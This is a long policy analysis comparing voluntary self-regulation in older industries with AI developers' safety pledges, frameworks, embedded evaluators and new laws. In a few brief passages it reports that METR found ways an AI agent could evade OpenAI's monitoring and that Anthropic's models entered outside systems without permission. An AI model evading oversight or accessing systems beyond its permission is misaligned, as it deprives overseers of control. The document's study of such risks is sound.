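Companies may keep a voluntary promise because they fear what a regulator will do if they break it. Hugill and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Short and Toffel, among others, as evidence that meaningful self-regulation tends to depend on strong government monitoring. If so, a program that looks effective in a country with active inspectors can fail in one without them.

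The EPA's well-studied 33/50 program, which began in 1990, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Joining was easy, but the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of these chemicals under the Clean Air Act. Companies could therefore act early, in their own way, and get public credit for it.

Researchers disagree about how much the program achieved. Coglianese and Nash describe one estimate that it cut participants' toxic releases by about 28% in its first three years. Another study found that companies had made most of the reductions before the program began, which suggests they joined to take credit for work they had already done. In the chemical industry, the apparent benefit disappeared when a researcher excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out under an international treaty.

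Studies agree more on why companies acted. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that companies cut pollution to avoid enforcement, boycotts and new regulation, but no sign that they did so to attract environmentally minded customers. Reductions were also larger in states where environmental groups had more members. Those states may have been more likely to regulate, or their residents may have put more pressure on companies directly.

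A government can weaken this pressure by rewarding companies for joining. Participants in 33/50 faced fewer inspections and enforcement actions, even though the program had not offered this. Mexico's Clean Industry Program went further and exempted plants from inspection for two years after they were certified. To be certified, a plant had to hire outside auditors to find violations and complete a plan to correct them. After the two years, certified plants were as likely to be fined as other plants. This could still be an improvement, because the program tended to attract dirtier plants that had been fined before.

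Weak government is often the reason for trying a voluntary program. Mexican officials chose one for the tanning industry because they could not enforce ordinary rules there, but Coglianese and Nash report that the same weaknesses undermined the program. Chile's agreements with industry were more successful, which researchers attributed to the country's relatively strong environmental regulation and to clear deadlines, monitoring and penalties for companies that did not comply.

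But a strong regulator is not always necessary. Many of Gap's suppliers operate in countries that enforce labor law weakly, and factories in Bangladesh set up functioning safety committees only when their customers enforced a law that the government had neglected. A powerful buyer can do some of a regulator's job, at least for the factories that depend on its orders.

### Why the features are hard to separate

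Strict programs attract different companies than lenient ones do. If a program begins to expel polluters, some will leave and others will never apply, so its average member will become cleaner even if no company changes its behavior. An evaluator could mistake this selection for evidence that the rule improved companies' behavior.

Strictness can also reduce a program's total effect by keeping out the companies with the most to improve. That total is roughly

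number of participants × average effect on each participant

A demanding program that cuts pollution by 20% at 100 plants would prevent as much pollution as an easy one that cuts it by 2% at 1,000 similar plants, but the demanding program would look ten times as effective in a study of its members. Coglianese and Nash note that programs with the greatest benefits for members tend to attract the fewest members, because governments also set demanding conditions for joining them. The Performance Track had only about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have joined. The 33/50 program attracted many more companies when it was easy to enter, and an attempt to continue it with tougher conditions failed.

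A second difficulty is that initiatives adopt several features at once. The chemical distributors adopted compulsory audits and expulsion together, under pressure from their suppliers, so nobody can tell which of the three mattered most. Gap combined its threats with continued advice and, about a year later, more frequent audits for some failing factories. The effect of the threats stayed about the same size when Amengual and Distelhorst left out factories that Gap had quickly re-audited, though some of the estimates became less certain.

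Features may also depend on one another. For example, a threat of expulsion means little if nobody inspects the members, and inspections may change little if no penalty follows. A study that added up the separate effects of monitoring and sanctions could miss this dependence.

Even a large meta-analysis can only partly solve this problem. Monitoring, sanctions and transparency can each be present or absent, which makes eight possible combinations. Flankova and colleagues covered 23 programs, which is fewer than three per combination even if they were spread evenly. More studies of the same programs would clarify each program's effect but would not add new designs to compare.

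Associations may also tighten their rules because members are doing badly, as the association behind Responsible Care did when performance leveled off in some areas. Strict rules could then coincide with poor results they did not cause. The study of Gap's suppliers avoids most of these problems because it compared nearly identical factories under the same rules. It therefore deserves more weight here than broader comparisons of dozens of programs, even though it covers only one company.

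| Feature | Best evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of lost orders | Gap's suppliers just above and below the pass mark | Next audit score 0.8 standard deviations higher; 22 points more likely to pass | Fairly high for large buyers with long-term suppliers, low for others |
| Expulsion | Four US trade association codes | Codes that expelled members avoided attracting dirtier companies; effect on conduct unknown | Low |
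| Outside verification | ISO 14001 facilities; Responsible Care before and after certification | One week less out of compliance; no significant change in emissions or accidents | Moderate that checking management systems has little effect |
| Transparency | Factories in countries with a freer press; soy farms on a public land registry | Better compliance and less clearing, but neither isolates publicity | Low by itself, moderate when buyers act on the information |
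| Outside pressure | The 33/50 program | Estimates range from little or no effect to a 28% cut in toxic releases | Moderate that it helps, low on how much |
| Strict rules overall | Meta-analysis of 23 environmental programs | Better environmental performance than under lax rules | Moderate on direction, low on which rule matters |

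## Have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

AI developers have made their safety pledges mostly to governments, without the sanctions or outside monitoring associated with better conduct in other industries. They have kept some of these pledges. By the end of 2024, there was public evidence that companies had done about half of what they promised the White House. By the end of 2025, 12 of 20 companies had published the safety framework they promised at a summit in Seoul. But by mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped the most demanding promise, to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe enough.

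### Promises to governments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made in July 2023. The companies agreed to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy and run a model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish each major model's capabilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

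Some of these promises covered less than they seemed to. In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. Read strictly, this excluded GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

The Seoul pledge was more specific. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy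 a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds. Four more companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Other pledges are narrower. At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI developers promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

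None of these pledges created a multistakeholder initiative. Civil society groups have no vote on the terms or on whether a company has kept them. Under the Seoul pledge, companies need only explain how, "if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess the companies' risks and whether they follow their frameworks. A company could meet that requirement by stating that it involves nobody. Neither the White House nor the two governments behind the Seoul pledge set up a body to check compliance, so outside researchers have had to check it using public documents.

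### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each of the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if these documents showed it had done what the indicator required, and zero if they didn't. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

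The 16 companies scored 52% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best on this commitment, but each met only two of its three indicators. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave zero both to companies that had done nothing and to those that had acted without publishing what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish their actions. Companies have the best excuse for saying little about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account of their defenses could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few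 weights to protect. Still, at least one company's public documents met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

Other features of the method raised the scores. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 got the points because they made no models that produce either, so the promise did not apply to them. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. These choices were reasonable because the commitments are vague and do not specify, for instance, how much progress on "advancing privacy" is enough. But they mean that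 companies may have done more or less than the 52% score suggests.

The study does not estimate what the companies would have done without the pledge, so it cannot show that the pledge changed their behavior. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

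The scores also suggest selection. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged less than 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual practices were closer to what the commitments required. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical advice on safety. Its advice may have helped, but its members also have the most advanced models and the largest safety teams.

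### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required a public document by a fixed date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that signatories have published. As of December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the other eight failed to honor their commitment. IBM had summarized its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung had issued a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a full framework. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing of the kind.

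At least one of the six had still not published a framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but they had not signed the Seoul pledge. In December 2024, they and 15 other Chinese companies had made a separate commitment to assess their models' safety before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 13 Chinese developers in which only three had published the results of any risk evaluation.

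The Seoul pledge explains only some of the 12 frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted theirs by the time it opened. Most of the others came out around the Paris deadline, which suggests that the pledge at least made companies publish sooner. The companies may also have been preparing for regulation, since the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that call for such frameworks.

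### What the frameworks require

A company can publish a framework on time but promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

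Those criteria are demanding for a young industry, and they come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI. So Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks. It would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median framework | Best existing practice on every criterion |
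|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. For example, they could appoint a senior officer responsible for risk, but most frameworks don't mention one. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

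These ratings assess companies' written commitments, not their compliance, which is much harder to judge when the wording is vague. If a company says only that it "may consider" pausing development, it has kept its word whether it pauses or not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly criticized xAI for setting risk thresholds without a procedure connecting them to its decisions about releasing a model.

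Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made the commitments in their frameworks weaker or less specific without clearly explaining why. Under the Seoul text, companies could change their approach as the science developed, but they promised to announce and explain any changes publicly. Weakening a framework without explanation therefore breaks the pledge, even if the change was sensible. By that standard, Anthropic's February 2026 revision, the best known, was unusually open.

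### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model crossed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If it could not do this in time, the original policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until it could comply.

The promise had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

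Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the main changes.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
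| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Public reporting | Documents on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

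Anthropic describes its safety goals as ambitious but says they are not "hard commitments." It promises to grade its own progress on them in public. Its new risk reports also cover models that the company uses only internally, if it thinks they pose significant extra risk. According to Williams and Freund, outside experts must review a report only if Anthropic has heavily redacted it and the model can do, or greatly speed up, the work of a top research team in a field that matters for international security.

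Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, it often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time a longer laboratory trial is finished, more powerful models are available. Second, governments have acted slowly, and American politics has turned against regulation. Third, one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which considers its own highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible."

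Anthropic also argues that the world could become less safe if it alone stopped, because less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI online, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke a promise when it changed the policy. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the rule later. But people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and he thinks breaking it will make agreements between AI companies, or with governments, harder to reach.

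His best evidence is past statements by Anthropic employees. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger responds that he had said only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise.

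Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but came to view the decision more favorably. They reason that Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause when required, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly replace the promise with something else. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

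They still see drawbacks. A company that breaks its own pause rule by releasing a dangerous model invites public outrage and perhaps regulation. If it instead publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and then releases the model anyway, few people may react. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A policy director at METR, which had worked with Anthropic on the first version, worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually in a "frog-boiling effect," with no single moment at which anyone has to act (quoted by Zhang and colleagues).

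It is hard to show that Anthropic strictly breached its policy, because the policy always allowed revisions and Anthropic says it made this one before reaching the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied. But the revision still undermined the promise, since the pause rule mattered only when following it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the rule as that point approached. The revision is also in tension with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it retained.

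The same policy provides some of the best evidence that an AI pledge changed what a company did. Anthropic says that, to comply with its own rules, it developed increasingly accurate filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it switched on the stricter safeguards for a model it could not clearly show was below the threshold. This is the company's own account, and it might have built similar filters anyway to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit. But the sequence of events is specific, and the safeguards are still in place. By Anthropic's account, they also came at a reasonable cost, whereas a pause could have lost the company its position in the industry.

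### The retreat elsewhere

Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some had begun weakening theirs earlier. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which lets companies lower their standards together. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined Anthropic in weakening or canceling promises to pause unilaterally. Some of the four said that whether they paused would depend on what competitors did.

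Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing together, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Institute notes that these offers apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. No company has promised to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

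The Institute's seven reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Wang and colleagues ranked the same three companies highest, in a slightly different order. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both assessments depend heavily on what companies disclose, and these three disclose the most. OpenAI, for instance, had the best score on the White House commitments and the Institute's best reviews for assessing risk. But The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack. The report, recounted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026), relied partly on internal emails, which scoring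 public documents could not have uncovered.

### New promises in late 2026

The hack helped prompt another pledge. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, assessments by outside auditors, and reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the government announced no way to enforce it.

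In early December, several developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the text, so civil society had a larger part in writing this pledge than in writing most of the others. But drafting the principles does not give the foundation any power to check whether companies follow them.

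The September agreement originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Outsiders should be able to tell fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to learn what the auditor discovers. The companies have accepted no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

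## What does the record predict for AI safety pledges?

The record of earlier voluntary initiatives suggests that AI developers will keep promises that take little effort to keep and are easy to check, and will weaken more demanding ones unless someone outside the company can penalize them. Most of that record comes from factories, farms and forests. Two earlier pledges by technology companies, one on hate speech and the other on government demands for censorship and user data, are closer to AI.

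### Earlier pledges by technology companies

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to a code of conduct on illegal online hate speech with the European Commission. The companies promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours and to remove illegal posts. To check whether they did, civil society groups and public bodies across the EU reported posts they thought illegal and recorded how each company responded. The Commission published the results of seven rounds of this monitoring.

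| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The threat of law probably contributed to the early rise. After the first round, the EU's justice commissioner warned the companies that they would have to improve quickly to show that a voluntary approach could work. In June 2017, after German testers had found that Twitter deleted only 1% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, Germany passed its own law, with fines of up to €50 million.

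The tests had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the code's effect from the effects of the German law or advertisers' complaints. They also counted removals without measuring how much hate speech remained, and nobody checked whether every reported post was illegal. Two digital rights groups, Access Now and European Digital Rights, left the Commission's talks in 2016, objecting that the companies and the Commission had negotiated the code without them and that the code let companies decide what the law forbids.

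Performance slipped after 2020, even though the code still applied and the tests continued. Each round used different posts and a slightly different list of companies, but these differences can hardly explain why the share of complaints reviewed promptly fell from 90% to 64%. In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Signatories now promise to review at least two-thirds of test complaints within 24 hours, and the auditors that large platforms must hire under the act check whether they do.

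The Global Network Initiative (GNI) relies on assessors instead of test complaints. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist. Member companies promise to limit how far they comply with government demands that violate users' rights. Every few years, each company hires a GNI-approved assessor, who examines its procedures and a sample of real government demands. The GNI's board, which includes company representatives, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts and improving.

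In the first three rounds, the board passed every company it judged (three in 2014, five in 2016 and eleven in 2020). The companies may all have deserved to pass, but a test of "good faith" is also hard to fail. Assessors also lacked some evidence, because companies could withhold legally privileged material and American law barred them from disclosing secret surveillance orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. It no longer believed that even an independent audit would uncover what governments secretly made companies do.

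### Who assesses AI companies, and on whose terms?

AI developers have recently begun to let outside assessors work inside their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case for such access. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development.

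Each developer chooses its own assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, whose staff began work in October, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and can use its internal tools. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

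OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026 and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

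Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower agreement. For six weeks, Transluce staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

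METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but its first assessment covers only one training run, the company's largest of its kind. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

Outside researchers told NPR that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), which is sensible for a security hole but can also delay embarrassing news.

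METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much redaction matters. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore learned what METR concluded but couldn't check most of the reasons. The GNI's published verdicts left readers in a similar position, although METR could at least describe what was missing.

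The public still learned something it would not have heard from Anthropic alone. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a higher figure plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

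Outside testing may also have changed what OpenAI does. In an October 2026 report on a three-week exercise there, METR described several ways an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring. When the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. OpenAI might have made this change anyway after the summer's hacks, but the change closely matches the gap in its monitoring.

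Critics doubt that these assessors are independent enough. Gyges notes that METR works from a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will. Twelve evaluation groups have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a standard on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard misses pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced many of the groups to the same donors and to former AI company staff.

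Shared donors and friendships do not show that anybody softened a report, and METR has published unwelcome findings about both companies. The companies' leverage over their evaluators is a more serious problem. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides whether to invite it back. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, plants could not choose their auditor, and a second team repeated some of the measurements.

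### What the law now requires

Three jurisdictions have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; do not retaliate against whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
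| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories write and follow a safety framework, and in many cases must have outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the act binds both companies. Meta must therefore show by other means that it controls severe risks.

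SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework or mislead the public about following it. Before the law took effect, a developer that did so risked mainly its reputation. But the law lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains, and the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause in February 2026, when it was already in force.

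The fines also differ greatly in size. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that, so in the American states the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine. A fine of 3% of revenue could affect even a very large company's decisions, if the Commission is willing to impose it.

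### AI pledges against the older record

The table compares AI pledges with older schemes on each feature that might help a pledge to work.

| Feature | AI pledges in December 2026 | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|
| Precise terms | Dates for hiring auditors, but few measurable limits on risk | Responsible Care, which had detailed practices but no emission limits |
| Independent monitoring | Outsiders inside two companies, which choose them and limit their access | Factory audits that the buyer or supplier arranges |
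| Sanctions | None in the pledges; fines under some laws | Responsible Care, which never expelled a member |
| Publication | Frameworks and main conclusions, with much of the evidence removed | The GNI's assessments |
| Market-wide coverage | Most leading American developers, but few Chinese ones | Brazilian slaughterhouses, whose suppliers could sell to others |
| Outside pressure | Strong after the 2026 hacks, with new laws in force or on the way | The EU hate speech code in its first years |
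| Remedy | No complaints procedure for people harmed | The cocoa industry's pledge |

The lack of sanctions is the largest gap, because sanctions have the best evidence behind them. The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no penalty for companies that break it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord mentions legislation only as something that may eventually make sense. That is a much vaguer threat than the one social media companies faced in 2016.

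People harmed by an AI system are worse off under these pledges than the villagers who complained to the RSPO, who at least had a complaint procedure. The main alternative is to sue, as in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. Courts can order compensation, but only after the harm and only for people who can prove who caused it.

### How far the comparison holds

In some ways AI should be easier to oversee than clothing or palm oil. A handful of companies build the most capable models, so regulators do not have to find thousands of hidden subcontractors. Many of the people watching these companies understand the technology well, and some have worked at them. But they cannot monitor AI development by satellite, as researchers did with soy, and they need the developer's permission to see most of what matters. Because there are so few developers, a joint promise to slow down also looks like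 a cartel, and opponents attacked the soy moratorium as one.

Companies find it harder to keep a promise when doing so would put them behind competitors. Soy traders gave up little by refusing crops from a small number of farms, while an AI developer that stops for six months could lose its place among the leaders. But safety failures also hurt companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the recent incidents. Basu adds that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions." The companies made sacrifices by taking these steps, but each chose when to take them and can decide when they end.

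AI risks also change faster than rules. The soy moratorium could use one cutoff date for more than a decade, but a test of what AI models can do may be out of date within months. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure it and companies make few claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Auditors may then end up checking paperwork, as Responsible Care's auditors did. But companies do make some claims that outsiders can test now, such as that a monitor covers every training run.

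The most worrying difference is that the worst harms may be rare and irreversible. If, hypothetically, the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year without pledges and 1% with them, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 82% and 90% respectively. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the pledges worked. Lesser failures happen more often and can give earlier warning. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. But those counts depend on companies noticing incidents and reporting them honestly.

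### Five conditional predictions

The percentages below are judgments, not calculations, and the predictions run to the end of 2027 unless they give another date.

Most developers will keep a promise that is easy to keep and has a public deadline. There is about an 85% chance that at least four of the six companies that signed the September 2026 agreement will have named an outside auditor by the end of January 2027, a month after the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, and most signatories of the Seoul pledge published a framework, though some were late.

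If a developer's own rules require it to hold back a major model while a rival sells a comparable one, and no law requires the delay, the developer will probably change or reinterpret its rules within six months. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and the soy traders left their agreement when staying became expensive. Confidence in this prediction is only about 75% because the recent slowdowns in training are evidence against it. The prediction would be wrong if a developer held back such a model for more than six months under its own rules.

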